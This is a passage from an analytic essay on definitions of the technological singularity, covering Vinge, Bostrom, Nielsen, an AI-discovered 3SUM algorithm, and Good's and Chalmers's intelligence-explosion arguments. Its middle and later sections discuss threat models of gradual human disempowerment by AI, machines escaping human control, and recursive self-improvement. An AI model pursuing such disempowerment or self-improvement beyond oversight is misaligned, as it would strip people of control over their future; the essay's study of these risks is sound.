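The rating system that chess federations use puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

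1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to about 0.91, and a lead of 800 raises it to about 0.99. So the result becomes easier to predict as the gap in strength grows, even though the moves become harder to predict.

The forecast depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. The rules of chess define winning, but the forecast would fail if a grandmaster were trying to lose. No such rules define the aims of a superhuman mind. Bostrom proposed looking at the people who build it, because they could influence its values, and its technology would then let it shape the world to fit those values. He suggested that the future might therefore run on a limited number of "tracks", one for each set of values the builders might plausibly hold, with each track ending in a world arranged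 to serve those values. He also expected a superhuman civilisation to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superhuman agents to obey some of the ordinary logic of economics.

Bostrom said that these forecasts are conditional. The builders might make a serious mistake and create something with values nobody intended. Even without a mistake, it might be hard to work out what a given set of values implies for the arrangement of matter. His argument moves much of the uncertainty from the distant future to the present, where people can at least study it.

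Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the e-mail discussion, concluded that people might get some simple predictions about superhumans right while missing nearly all of their thoughts. He observed that butterflies flee from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice and cockroaches do even better, living off human society. An insect's picture of humans leaves out almost everything but is right about several things the insect needs.

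### Can anyone steer towards the unknowable?

Bostrom had a more practical objection to making unpredictability part of the definition. He regarded it as a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible to get, not just scarce. People who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

Steering toward a good outcome requires only some idea of which choices make one more likely. Suppose people estimate a 60% chance of a good outcome from one way of building a superhuman machine and a 50% chance from another. That difference is a reason to prefer the first, even if nobody can describe either outcome in any detail. If the outcomes were strictly unpredictable, nobody could make such estimates, and there would be no such reason to prefer any action over another.

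Someone could still accept the conclusion, since a depressing claim can be true. But the objection shows that nobody can consistently hold the strict claim and also recommend a course of action. Vinge did both. In 1993 he wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and could make some outcomes less harmful than others, though he compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear. In 1998 he said that if the transition came slowly, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

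Hanson made a related complaint, that some of Vinge's admirers had begun to rebuke anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, on the grounds that it was unknowable. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, but he did not withdraw the word "unknowable". By the end of the discussion, Hanson concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhumans. That seems too harsh, because "less understandable" does add something to "big", but it fairly describes how little was left to test.

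### A horizon that moves

Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the future of technology, said in Hanson's debate that he preferred the term "concept horizon". A horizon depends on where the observer stands, and it recedes as the observer approaches. He thought most people had already reached the point of unpredictability, because hardly anyone had a working model of how modern civilisation develops.

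An example with dates shows the difference between a wall and a moving horizon. If people in year t can usefully foresee H years ahead, their view ends in year t + H. The figures below are invented, and each row starts in 2000 with people who can see 30 years ahead.

| How far people can see | View from 2000 ends in | From 2010 | From 2020 | From 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
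| Half a year less with each year that passes | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
| A full year less with each year that passes | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |

Only the bottom row shows a wall. People's view ends in 2030 whenever they look, so when that year arrives they can see nothing ahead. In the top row, the horizon retreats a year for every year that passes, so people never reach it. In the middle row, people see less and less far ahead, but the date at which their view ends still moves later. They reach it in 2060, thirty years later than they would have expected in 2000 if they had mistaken the horizon for a wall.

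Vinge's evidence does not distinguish between the last two rows. He reported that writers had lost the ability to look far ahead, which means that H has shrunk. To show that a wall exists, he would also need forecasters in different years to be unable to see past about the same date. Those forecasters must not have read Vinge.

The table also assumes that the people looking from 2030 are much like those who looked from 2000. If they have enhanced their minds, H could grow again. During the e-mail discussion, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human might properly speak of a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because he expected a far bigger change than the technological horizons people had crossed before, and because he doubted that the observer would remain the same observer after crossing. He said one could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but the change is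 so large that it would be strange to say the embryo had reached its horizon and moved on. If he is right, Chislenko's horizon cannot move with the observer, because no single observer exists both before and after the change.

### What the laws of nature rule out

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". In his view, people can predict something, to some degree, if they have reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By that standard, ruling out some possibilities is enough to know something about the future.

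Nielsen thought Vinge's position combined three hypotheses that could each be true or false independently. The Dominant AI Hypothesis is that machines will, within a few decades, take over every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that nobody can make predictions beyond that point. The Defeatist Hypothesis is that new technology will make possible everything that physics allows, so trying to predict is useless. Nielsen found the Dominant AI Hypothesis highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic.

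His case against defeatism was that people don't yet know what physics allows and can find out more without waiting for superhuman machines. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no civilisation will ever do it. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so they could have deduced this limit on all future technology more than fifty years earlier.

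There are also mathematical limits. One of Nielsen's examples was Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in general, whatever program it runs.

Vinge had toyed with the idea that, after the singularity, any goal that humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable. He granted that Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that would remain unattainable. This does little to weaken Vinge's position, though, because knowing such limits rules out some futures but doesn't help much in predicting the rest. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are probably what most people want to know about.

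His method also requires the limits to be real. A proof can establish that, but many of the limits that researchers rely on in the theory of computation are conjectures, which they believe because nobody has broken them. Two of the most widely used conjectures failed in October 2026.

### An algorithm that an AI found and people explained

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −9, 2, 4, 7, 15, three do, because −9 + 2 + 7 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and textbook methods take about n³ steps for n points. Decades of effort had reduced these step counts only slightly, so researchers hypothesized that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3. They then used these hypotheses to argue that many other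 problems were also hard.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) showed that both hypotheses were false by giving methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered the underlying algorithm. The two computer scientists then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it, and Claude checked the main results with a program that verifies proofs.

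The result is a fair test of the claims implied by "unknowable", because a machine made an advance that human experts had failed to make for decades. The advance was certainly unforeseen. Both problems reduce to one about finding triangles in networks, which many researchers had come to regard as "one of the most reliably hard problems" in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success.

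But people can understand it. Known methods turn both problems into the task of finding a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product by repeatedly splitting the work into smaller pieces, like a branching tree, and multiplying at the tips of the branches. The new algorithm visits only the tips that the chosen entries need. This saves work, even though each entry might need many tips, because each entry shares all but one of its tips with many other entries. Even a large set of entries therefore needs relatively few tips in total.

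The explanation supports Hanson's point about abstraction. In the version that Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote for nonexperts, the number of tips falls to half the number of entries in the full product only when the tables have more than 10⁹⁷ rows. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever observe this drop. People understand it by reasoning about tables of any size at once, which a goldfish can't do.

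Understanding also improved quickly, and within weeks of the discovery people were using what they had learned from it to find new things. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 17 November two other researchers had used teams of AI agents to help cut the explanation of the central step from about 18 pages to 7. The paper then gives a different algorithm for 3SUM with whole numbers, which avoids multiplying tables of numbers and takes about 5 pages to explain. This algorithm led Chan and colleagues to refute a similar hypothesis about finding five, seven or any larger odd number of numbers that add up to zero, which the original approach could not do.

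A defender of Vinge's strong claim could reply that the gap between experts and a model that beats them at their own problem is still far smaller than the gap between those experts and goldfish. A mathematical proof is also an especially favorable case for human understanding, because a reader can check it one step at a time and people had posed the question in the first place. An AI's plan for a company or a war might not break down into steps that people can check.

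Researchers also don't explain every result that AI helps produce. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked with Claude to produce algorithms with slightly better exponents, but these were much more complicated and they left them out of the paper. Chan and colleagues mention another AI-generated solution to 3SUM that a proof-checking program had verified but nobody had explained in writing. People can know that such a result is true without knowing why, though they may still be able to understand the reasons. Poor writing was the obstacle in a different AI-written proof, nearly 100 pages long, that Quanta Magazine reported on. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and another mathematician, Phillip Engel, then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument.

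The volume of results may be a bigger obstacle than their depth. If a result like the one on 3SUM took two specialists a month to digest, and a thousand such results arrived every month, keeping up would take two thousand specialists. With fewer, people could understand any result they chose but not all of them. The backlog would grow, as in the Adaptation definition, without people ever reaching Vinge's wall.

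## Progress that no longer bears on human affairs

The Irrelevance definition places the singularity at the point where technological progress and human affairs stop affecting each other. Unpredictability alone would not meet this definition, because people could be unable to foresee where technology is going and still feel its effects every day.

This is the least well documented of the five definitions. No prominent writer seems to have proposed it outright, so it is best read as one interpretation of Ulam's remark that human affairs as we know them "could not continue", with some support from later authors who imagined progress continuing apart from people. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* comes close when it urges people to act before the singularity "passes beyond any scope of human influence", but as a warning, not a definition. The page borrows its idea of a singularity from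 the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about situations where a tiny cause decides a large outcome, such as a rock poised on a mountainside. A light push determines which valley the rock falls into, and after that nobody can undo the fall. If the singularity is like this, human influence over it is greatest just before it ends.

Vinge, by contrast, wrote in his 1993 essay that the singularity would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs" as it approached. He also thought it might destroy humanity.

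The phrase "cease to bear on each other" is ambiguous. Progress could stop affecting people, people could stop affecting progress, or progress could end, in which case there would be nothing left to affect anyone. That gives three readings, and the names below are only labels of convenience:

- Separation: technology keeps advancing, but most people would live the same lives without the advances.
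- Disempowerment: technology keeps advancing, but the advances would be the same whatever people wanted or did.
- Exhaustion: technology stops advancing, because little that is both useful and possible remains to be invented.

Taken literally, "each other" requires Separation and Disempowerment together, but most of the authors who come near the definition describe only one of them.

### A minority that passes out of view

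The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford described Separation in Hanson's 1998 debate. He expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity, and thought that if a small fraction of people did go "beyond view", the rest would barely be aware of it. He also doubted that the minority would get as far as enthusiasts hoped, because breakdowns and power failures slow any runaway process and the laws of physics would still apply.

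Benford's remarks are in tension with each other. He said that the minority would have to defend its necessities against "outraged humanity", since envy is eternal, and that it would need dealings with everyone else to command any physical power. But people wouldn't be outraged by a minority they barely noticed, and a minority that depended on other people's farms and power stations would still be closely involved with them. Vinge replied that those who left would probably soon have their own infrastructure. That would end the dependence, but it would also require more mines and factories, on the same planet at least at first.

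In the same debate, Anders Sandberg, who has written widely on the singularity, raised the possibility that a minority could pull away by advancing faster than its knowledge spreads. Suppose everyone else gets each invention 20 years late. If technology improves by 3% a year, the minority's technology is about 1.8 times as good as everyone else's. If it improves by 30% a year, it is about 190 times as good. Even this gap isn't Separation, which requires that the inventions never reach everyone else. Here they arrive late, so everyone else's technology also improves by 30% a year.

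The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, may come closest to a real case. They refuse contact with outsiders, and the last three centuries of invention have probably made little difference to their daily lives. Yet when a freighter ran aground on their reef in 1981, they salvaged its iron for tools. Their isolation will also last only as long as the Indian government, which is far more powerful than they are, chooses to forbid anyone to land.

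In the same debate, Michael Nielsen made a comparison with bacteria. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant form of life on earth, depending on what "dominant" means. Superintelligent machines might similarly dominate some niche that people have never seriously occupied, and so have little reason to compete with people. Life would go on much as before in the areas people care about. Vinge thought this plausible and added that people might mistake such a mind for a force of nature. The cleverest machines might prefer to live on a neutron star, the collapsed remnant of a larger star, where data could move faster. He worried, though, that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck on earth with us.

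The comparison with bacteria is better evidence for coexistence than for irrelevance. Bacteria kill people, people make antibiotics, and bacteria evolve resistance to them. Microbes that live in rock kilometres underground would be a better example of Separation, since hardly anything in human history has affected them. But unlike people, those microbes don't need sunlight, farmland or fresh air.

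If Separation happened, statistics about ordinary life, such as how long people live and how they spend their days, would level off while the minority or the machines kept making progress. This could happen over a thousand years without surprising anyone. Benford's version also requires only a group that other people stop learning from, not superintelligence. For most people, the result would be neither a disaster nor much of a benefit. They would keep what they had but wouldn't benefit from new discoveries by the minority or the machines, such as a cure for cancer.

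### Machines that choose the research and use the results

Cattle on a modern farm are in the opposite position. They have no say in how farming develops, but every change in feed, transport or slaughter affects them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to describe what might happen to people as AI improves.

The argument is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A café needs customers with money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, firms no longer need people as workers, and people have less to spend as customers. Governments that rely on taxes from AI companies have less reason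 to listen to voters. This can happen without any AI plotting against people, because firms that keep people in charge of every decision will lose business to firms that don't.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose machines' own activities begin as 1% of the economy and grow by 20% a year, while everything that serves people grows by 2% a year. After 50 years, people have 2.7 times as much as they started with, but the part of the economy that serves them is less than 3% of the total. By then, almost all economic activity might consist of machines building computers and running calculations for "human-irrelevant goals". In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

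The paper focuses on the economy, culture and the state, and says only that similar arguments could apply to research. Such an argument might begin with laboratories letting AI choose their experiments because labs that wait for a committee to decide fall behind. Students would see this and stop training as scientists. A generation later, hardly anyone could judge whether the machines were working on the right problems, and the machines' discoveries would be used mainly in their own projects.

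The main sign of Disempowerment would be that protests, elections and boycotts no longer changed the direction of research. By contrast, when AIDS activists in the United States demanded faster access to experimental drugs in the late 1980s, regulators changed their procedures. The number of decisions AI makes is a poorer sign, because someone who delegates a decision and can take it back hasn't lost control of it.

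Disempowerment doesn't require speed, surprise or superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, and they have already warned their readers about it. Machines need to be cheaper than people and about as good at nearly everything, but they don't need to greatly exceed the best human minds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline. They describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition, although people threatened by new technology have often organised and fought back. He thinks the expectation of a technological singularity might itself cause a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society works, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Progress would then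 have overturned human affairs before it arrived, which is close to the opposite of being irrelevant to them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies growing rich from AI could use the money to influence both laws and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but not to expect them to win. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would probably be most effective early on, when the danger is hardest to see.

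Whether Disempowerment is bad depends partly on how the machines treat people. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals it chose. Someone who cares only about comfort might not mind that loss, but should still worry that nobody could do anything if the machines' behaviour changed.

### Either one without the other

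Separation and Disempowerment can each occur alone, as the examples in the table show.

| | People can redirect progress | People cannot redirect progress |
|---|---|---|
| Progress changes most people's lives | Ordinary modern life | Machines run all research, and their medicines and weapons reach everyone |
| Progress leaves most people's lives alone | Machines do nothing but pure mathematics, at people's request, and hardly anyone looks at the results | Machines leave for another star and never come back |

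The top right-hand case is Disempowerment without Separation, in which people might live to 150 but have no influence over anything. The bottom left-hand case is Separation without Disempowerment, because people could stop the mathematics tomorrow but have no particular reason to. Only the case in which the machines leave for another star fits the full definition, and it gives people the least to worry about.

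Benford's minority is harder to classify because it directs its own progress. If its members still count as people, people haven't lost control. If they have changed too much to count as people, the same events are also a case of Disempowerment.

### Nothing useful left to invent

In his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent gave the fullest argument that progress is coming to an end. According to side-by-side reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, two professors at the California Institute of Technology, Stent thought that progress depends on people with a strong drive to master their surroundings, and that insecurity produces this drive. But progress makes life secure, and people who grow up in security have less of the drive.

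Stent also argued that research would become less and less useful once it had defeated hunger, cold and disease. He thought that chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left. Physics and mathematics had no natural end, but physics was becoming too expensive and its aims less and less clear, and evolution might not have equipped the human brain for the mathematics that came next. Most people would then settle into what Stent called "the new Polynesia", a life of pleasure through drugs, virtual reality or electrical stimulation of the brain (Horgan, *The End of Science*, 1997).

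These are separate arguments, and only the one about usefulness leads to Exhaustion. If people merely lose interest, plenty remains to be invented, and a less contented generation could start again. So could machines, whose research ability doesn't depend on an insecure childhood. Machines also weaken Stent's point about mathematics. The limits of the human brain had not stopped mathematics by 2026, when Claude found the algorithm behind the 3SUM result. If machines went on to do all mathematics, the result would be nearer to Disempowerment than to Exhaustion.

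Dickerson objected that Stent had overlooked the invention of farming, around 9000 BC. He imagined a scholar of hunting who sees people penning up animals instead of chasing them and concludes that the noblest human qualities are finished. But the surplus from farming supported full-time craftsmen, and eventually writing and cities, which no hunter could have imagined wanting. An early farmer who measured progress by the number of newly domesticated species would also have concluded that progress was over, because nearly all the important ones came early. The example suggests that people are bad at telling when useful inventions have run out, because new inventions change what is useful, though it doesn't prove that something new always turns up.

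Horgan answered the objection that people have always wrongly predicted the end of discovery. The anecdote most often used to support it, about an American patent official who resigned because he thought everything had been invented, is false. Horgan thought it more reasonable to see the last few centuries of rapid progress as a fluke than as a permanent condition. He argued that applied science was also nearing its limits, because the prospect of cheap fusion power had receded and biologists doubted that anyone could abolish ageing. Both would be extremely useful, so if progress stops before achieving them, people will still want things they can't have.

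Physical limits make some kind of end very likely. Vinding's *The future of growth* cites a calculation by Hanson. If the world economy kept doubling about every 15 years, it would double 667 times in ten thousand years and become about 10²⁰⁰ times as large as it is now. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth has to slow at some point, but this argument doesn't rule out thousands of years of useful inventions first.

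In the 1990s Sandberg distinguished several things that people meant by "singularity". One of them was the inflexion point, where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down. This is sometimes taken for the end of progress, but it comes well before it. Suppose progress follows the usual S-shaped curve,

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−rt)),

where K is the highest level it can reach, r sets how quickly it gets there and t is the number of years since the inflexion point. Progress is fastest at t = 0, when P is exactly half of K. If r is 0.1, then 2.5% of everything that people will ever achieve arrives in that one year. It takes another 46 years to reach 99% of K, and by then the yearly gain is only about 0.1% of K. At the inflexion point, then, half of all progress is still to come and each year brings more change than at any other time. If that is the singularity, it is about as far from irrelevance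 as progress ever gets.

Progress may not follow such a curve. Sandberg (2009) reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in current models. The curve will level off only if further progress becomes harder as it goes on.

Bostrom has written about life after technological progress has levelled off. He uses "technological maturity" for the state in which control over nature is close to the maximum possible (*New Book Summary*). The website for his 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*, describes a "post-instrumental" condition, meaning that no practical task requires people's work any longer. In the book, he also calls this a "solved world". In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he said that people could in principle get most of the way there without advanced AI, by writing a separate program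 for every task, but that AI would make it far easier.

A solved world would not satisfy everyone. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht. No invention can give both what they want, and neither could earn a bigger yacht by working harder, because nobody would pay for human work.

People in such a world would still depend on technology for almost everything. The review by Hammerton (2024) mentions tiny robots that exercise people's bodies while they sleep, and brain editing that replaces study. Once progress was exhausted, no new technology would affect human affairs, but existing technology still would.

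Hammerton explains that Bostrom worries less about job losses than about a deeper redundancy, in which people can't usefully do even the things they now do for their own benefit. Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks people could have intense pleasure and beauty, and could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Hammerton objects, fairly, that Bostrom never shows how to weigh these goods against the loss of purpose. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* doubts that the question would arise for humans at all, because anyone living in such a world would want to change into something else. If so, human affairs as we know them would end, much as in Ulam's sentence, but by people's own choice.

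Exhaustion requires neither speed nor superintelligence, and it would make the future easier to foresee, because each decade would look like the one before. It is therefore almost the reverse of the Horizon definition. Vinge used Stent's golden age to name what would happen without superhuman minds, when tools became so complicated that progress levelled off. An end to progress would be a singularity under the Exhaustion definition, but for Vinge it would show that the singularity had failed to happen.

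### Must very advanced progress leave people behind?

It is tempting to think that progress has to become irrelevant to people if it goes far enough. The argument might run like this:

1. People have a limited number of needs, and technology will eventually meet all of them.
2. Beyond that point, progress will serve purposes that people neither share nor understand.
3. Therefore it will make no difference to them.

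The premises are doubtful, since people who can live to 100 may well want to live to 200. Even if they are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because progress that can't help people any further can still harm them, and people don't have to understand something to be affected by it. In December 1938, hardly anyone outside a few laboratories could have followed the experiment that revealed nuclear fission. Less than seven years later, an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Similarly, Vinge's goldfish understand nothing about human affairs, yet people bred them from carp and decide whether they live in a pond or a bowl.

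Machines on earth would also compete with people for land. In the example of relative disempowerment, the economy grows about 94-fold in 50 years. If land rents rise in proportion, people who are 2.7 times richer face rents about 94 times higher. This is one way relative disempowerment could become absolute. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar competition for energy and raw materials.

The atmosphere is even harder to divide. The earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use about 20 terawatts of power. If machines ran reactors that gave off 1,200 terawatts of heat, 1% of what the earth absorbs from the sun, they would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far. People would feel that warming even if they didn't understand what the reactors were for. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the rate Vinding uses,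 it would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 180 years.

A defender of Separation can reply that the machines might leave. Space has far more energy and material than the earth, and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec imagined a future in which old-style humans keep the earth while competition is fierce everywhere else. This would remove most of the conflict over land and heat. But the machines would have to leave the solar system entirely, since anything that collected a large part of the sun's light could leave the earth in the dark. They would also have to stay away when they ran short of something the earth had. People's separation would therefore depend on the restraint of a stronger party, as it does on North Sentinel Island.

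Medicines and weapons raise a similar difficulty, because a vaccine or an engineered virus can reach people who have never heard of the laboratory that made it. The defender can answer that machines with their own aims would have no reason to distribute either. That may be true of vaccines, but machines that used weapons against one another on earth could kill people without having any interest in them.

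The most important objection to Disempowerment is that people may own the machines. If they do, the profits go to them, and what they buy still determines what the machines invent. They don't need to work or understand the research, just as a shareholder in a drug company doesn't need to understand chemistry. In the example about rents, people who owned the land would collect the higher rents and might become very rich. Workers' 60% share of income could then fall to zero while consumers still did most of the spending.

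Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners would be under pressure to hand over their decisions to machines, which would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Most people also own very little, so they would depend on the government to share the profits. Citizens now have some influence over governments because governments need their taxes. On this view, if the money came from machines instead, redistribution would solve the economic problem but give the government power over citizens, as in some oil states, where rulers who live on exports can ignore the public.

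The reply shows that ownership isn't sufficient, but not that people must lose control. Some states with large oil revenues, such as Norway, have remained democracies, though Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that much depends on the institutions people have before the machines take over the work.

### Nothing left to keep up with

Under the Adaptation definition, progress matters to people more than ever, because they have to keep adjusting to it and can't do so in time. Wheatley, for example, worried mainly about jobs. He pointed out that people are among the most expensive things businesses pay for, so employers have a strong reason to automate. There would be trouble if the people working on automation could outpace a significant part of the workforce, even if machines couldn't outsmart everyone.

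Separation and Exhaustion would remove that pressure. If progress stopped affecting people, or stopped altogether, they would have no new changes to adjust to and would clear any backlog. Disempowerment alone would not remove the pressure, because machines that ignored people's wishes might change people's surroundings every week or leave them unchanged for a century.

Even so, one could lead to the other. A worker who can't keep up loses wages, and with them the spending and bargaining power that gave people some influence over progress. People might also stop trying to keep up. According to Dickerson, Stent himself observed that people become alienated and withdraw when change comes too fast to accept within a lifetime. If enough people withdrew, and others let them, a society could go from being overwhelmed by progress to hardly noticing it within a couple of generations.

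## Minds greater than human as the defining event

The Adaptation, Horizon and Irrelevance definitions describe what a singularity would do to people and leave its cause open. The Superintelligence definition specifies the cause, minds greater than human, but not whether people would then fall behind, become unable to foresee the future or lose their influence.

Because this definition names a cause, it excludes the same upheaval if something else brings it about, and it might include a superhuman mind that stayed in a laboratory and changed nothing. Most versions therefore also include something about what the new minds do, though they vary in how much.

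### Good's argument

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of such ideas. I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959, and he named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument runs:

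1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the steps before it, but it covers only one round of design. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained how the design step repeats. If people designed the first machine, and it can design a better machine than any that people can design, then it can design a better machine than itself. Its successor is an even better designer, so the same reasoning applies to it, and so on.

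Step 4 needs a further premise about how hard each successive improvement is, because improvements can continue forever without producing an explosion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, each machine is still more intelligent than the one before, but none is ever 22% more intelligent than the first. Good's argument also leaves out how long a generation takes.

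There is evidence that improvements get harder. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an economic study of computer chips, which found that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put vastly more money and labour into them. This means Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, but it doesn't refute him, since machines that do research could supply the extra labour themselves.

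Good also started with an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition far surpasses every human, so the explosion only widens a gap that is already large.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers started lower and divided the climb into stages. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

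1. Unless a defeater intervenes, somebody will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
4. So superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless a defeater prevents it.

Chalmers chose these time limits to be cautious, and they make this a much slower story than most people associate with the word "explosion".

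A defeater is anything that stops humans or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It may be circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, such as a government ban on the research or the machines' lack of interest in building successors. Chalmers did not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the argument trivially true. If improvement becomes too hard, the machines lack the capacity, so the argument is wrong and no defeater is involved.

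Premise 2 depends on how people create AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software has a similar limitation, because a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. Chalmers expected machine learning to do better, because once people had a learning algorithm that produced AI, they could probably soon improve it.

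The computer scientist Toby Walsh replied in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people, rather than the speech recognition systems, had improved deep learning, and they had found it difficult. This evidence carries less weight than it did in 2016. Claude found a 3SUM algorithm that improves on a method experts had barely improved in decades, though the new algorithm isn't a learning algorithm.

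Premise 3 contains the assumption that Good left out. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In its defence, he observed that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example shows that a small advantage can matter enormously once, but it is weaker evidence that the same advantage would help again at every later stage.

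The argument can also work without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. It then requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as science. If programs became ever better at writing programs but no better at anything else, the explosion would have little consequence for anyone. Chalmers summarized the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". He thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent a singularity.

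### A glut of technical riches

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. In the same 1993 essay, he noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress when he spoke of a singularity, and wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

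This contradicts the Adaptation definition. Riches that people never properly absorb are a backlog that never clears, which is what a careful defender of that definition would require for a singularity. Vinge described the same situation as one in which the singularity had failed to happen. The definitions also disagree in the opposite case. Suppose a superhuman mind appears and gives people one invention every twenty years, and they adjust comfortably to each. What Vinge called the essence of the singularity is then present, even though nobody has fallen behind.

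In Hanson's 1998 debate, Bostrom considered a future in which people have nanotechnology that can build almost anything atom by atom, but no superintelligence. He expected progress to be very fast by today's standards but not a singularity, because the design problems would be huge. Vinge agreed. Under the Adaptation definition, whether this future counts as a singularity depends on how quickly people adjust.

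The two sides can still watch for some of the same signs. Vinge expected machines to take over increasingly high-level work as the singularity approached, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Wheatley had much the same worry, but he considered people's failure to keep up to be the singularity itself, rather than a symptom of its approach as Vinge did.

### Overtaking, self-improvement and runaway

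Later in his essay, Vinge described an "intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". That gives the singularity two essences, and they aren't the same. A mind can be greater than human without running away. Three claims need separating here, and the names are again only labels:

- Overtaking: some mind surpasses the best human minds.
- Self-improvement: minds design better minds, which go on to do the same.
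- Runaway: they do this fast enough to leave people far behind.

Overtaking could occur without Self-improvement if a superhuman machine saw no advantage in creating a rival. Self-improvement could also begin without Overtaking. Chalmers noted that a system well below human level might be able to improve itself and so start the process, though he knew of no clear example. Walsh similarly asked why growth should take off at the human level of intelligence rather than at some level below or above it. If the self-improvement loop is what matters, the relevant threshold is the ability to improve one's own design, which need not coincide with the human level.

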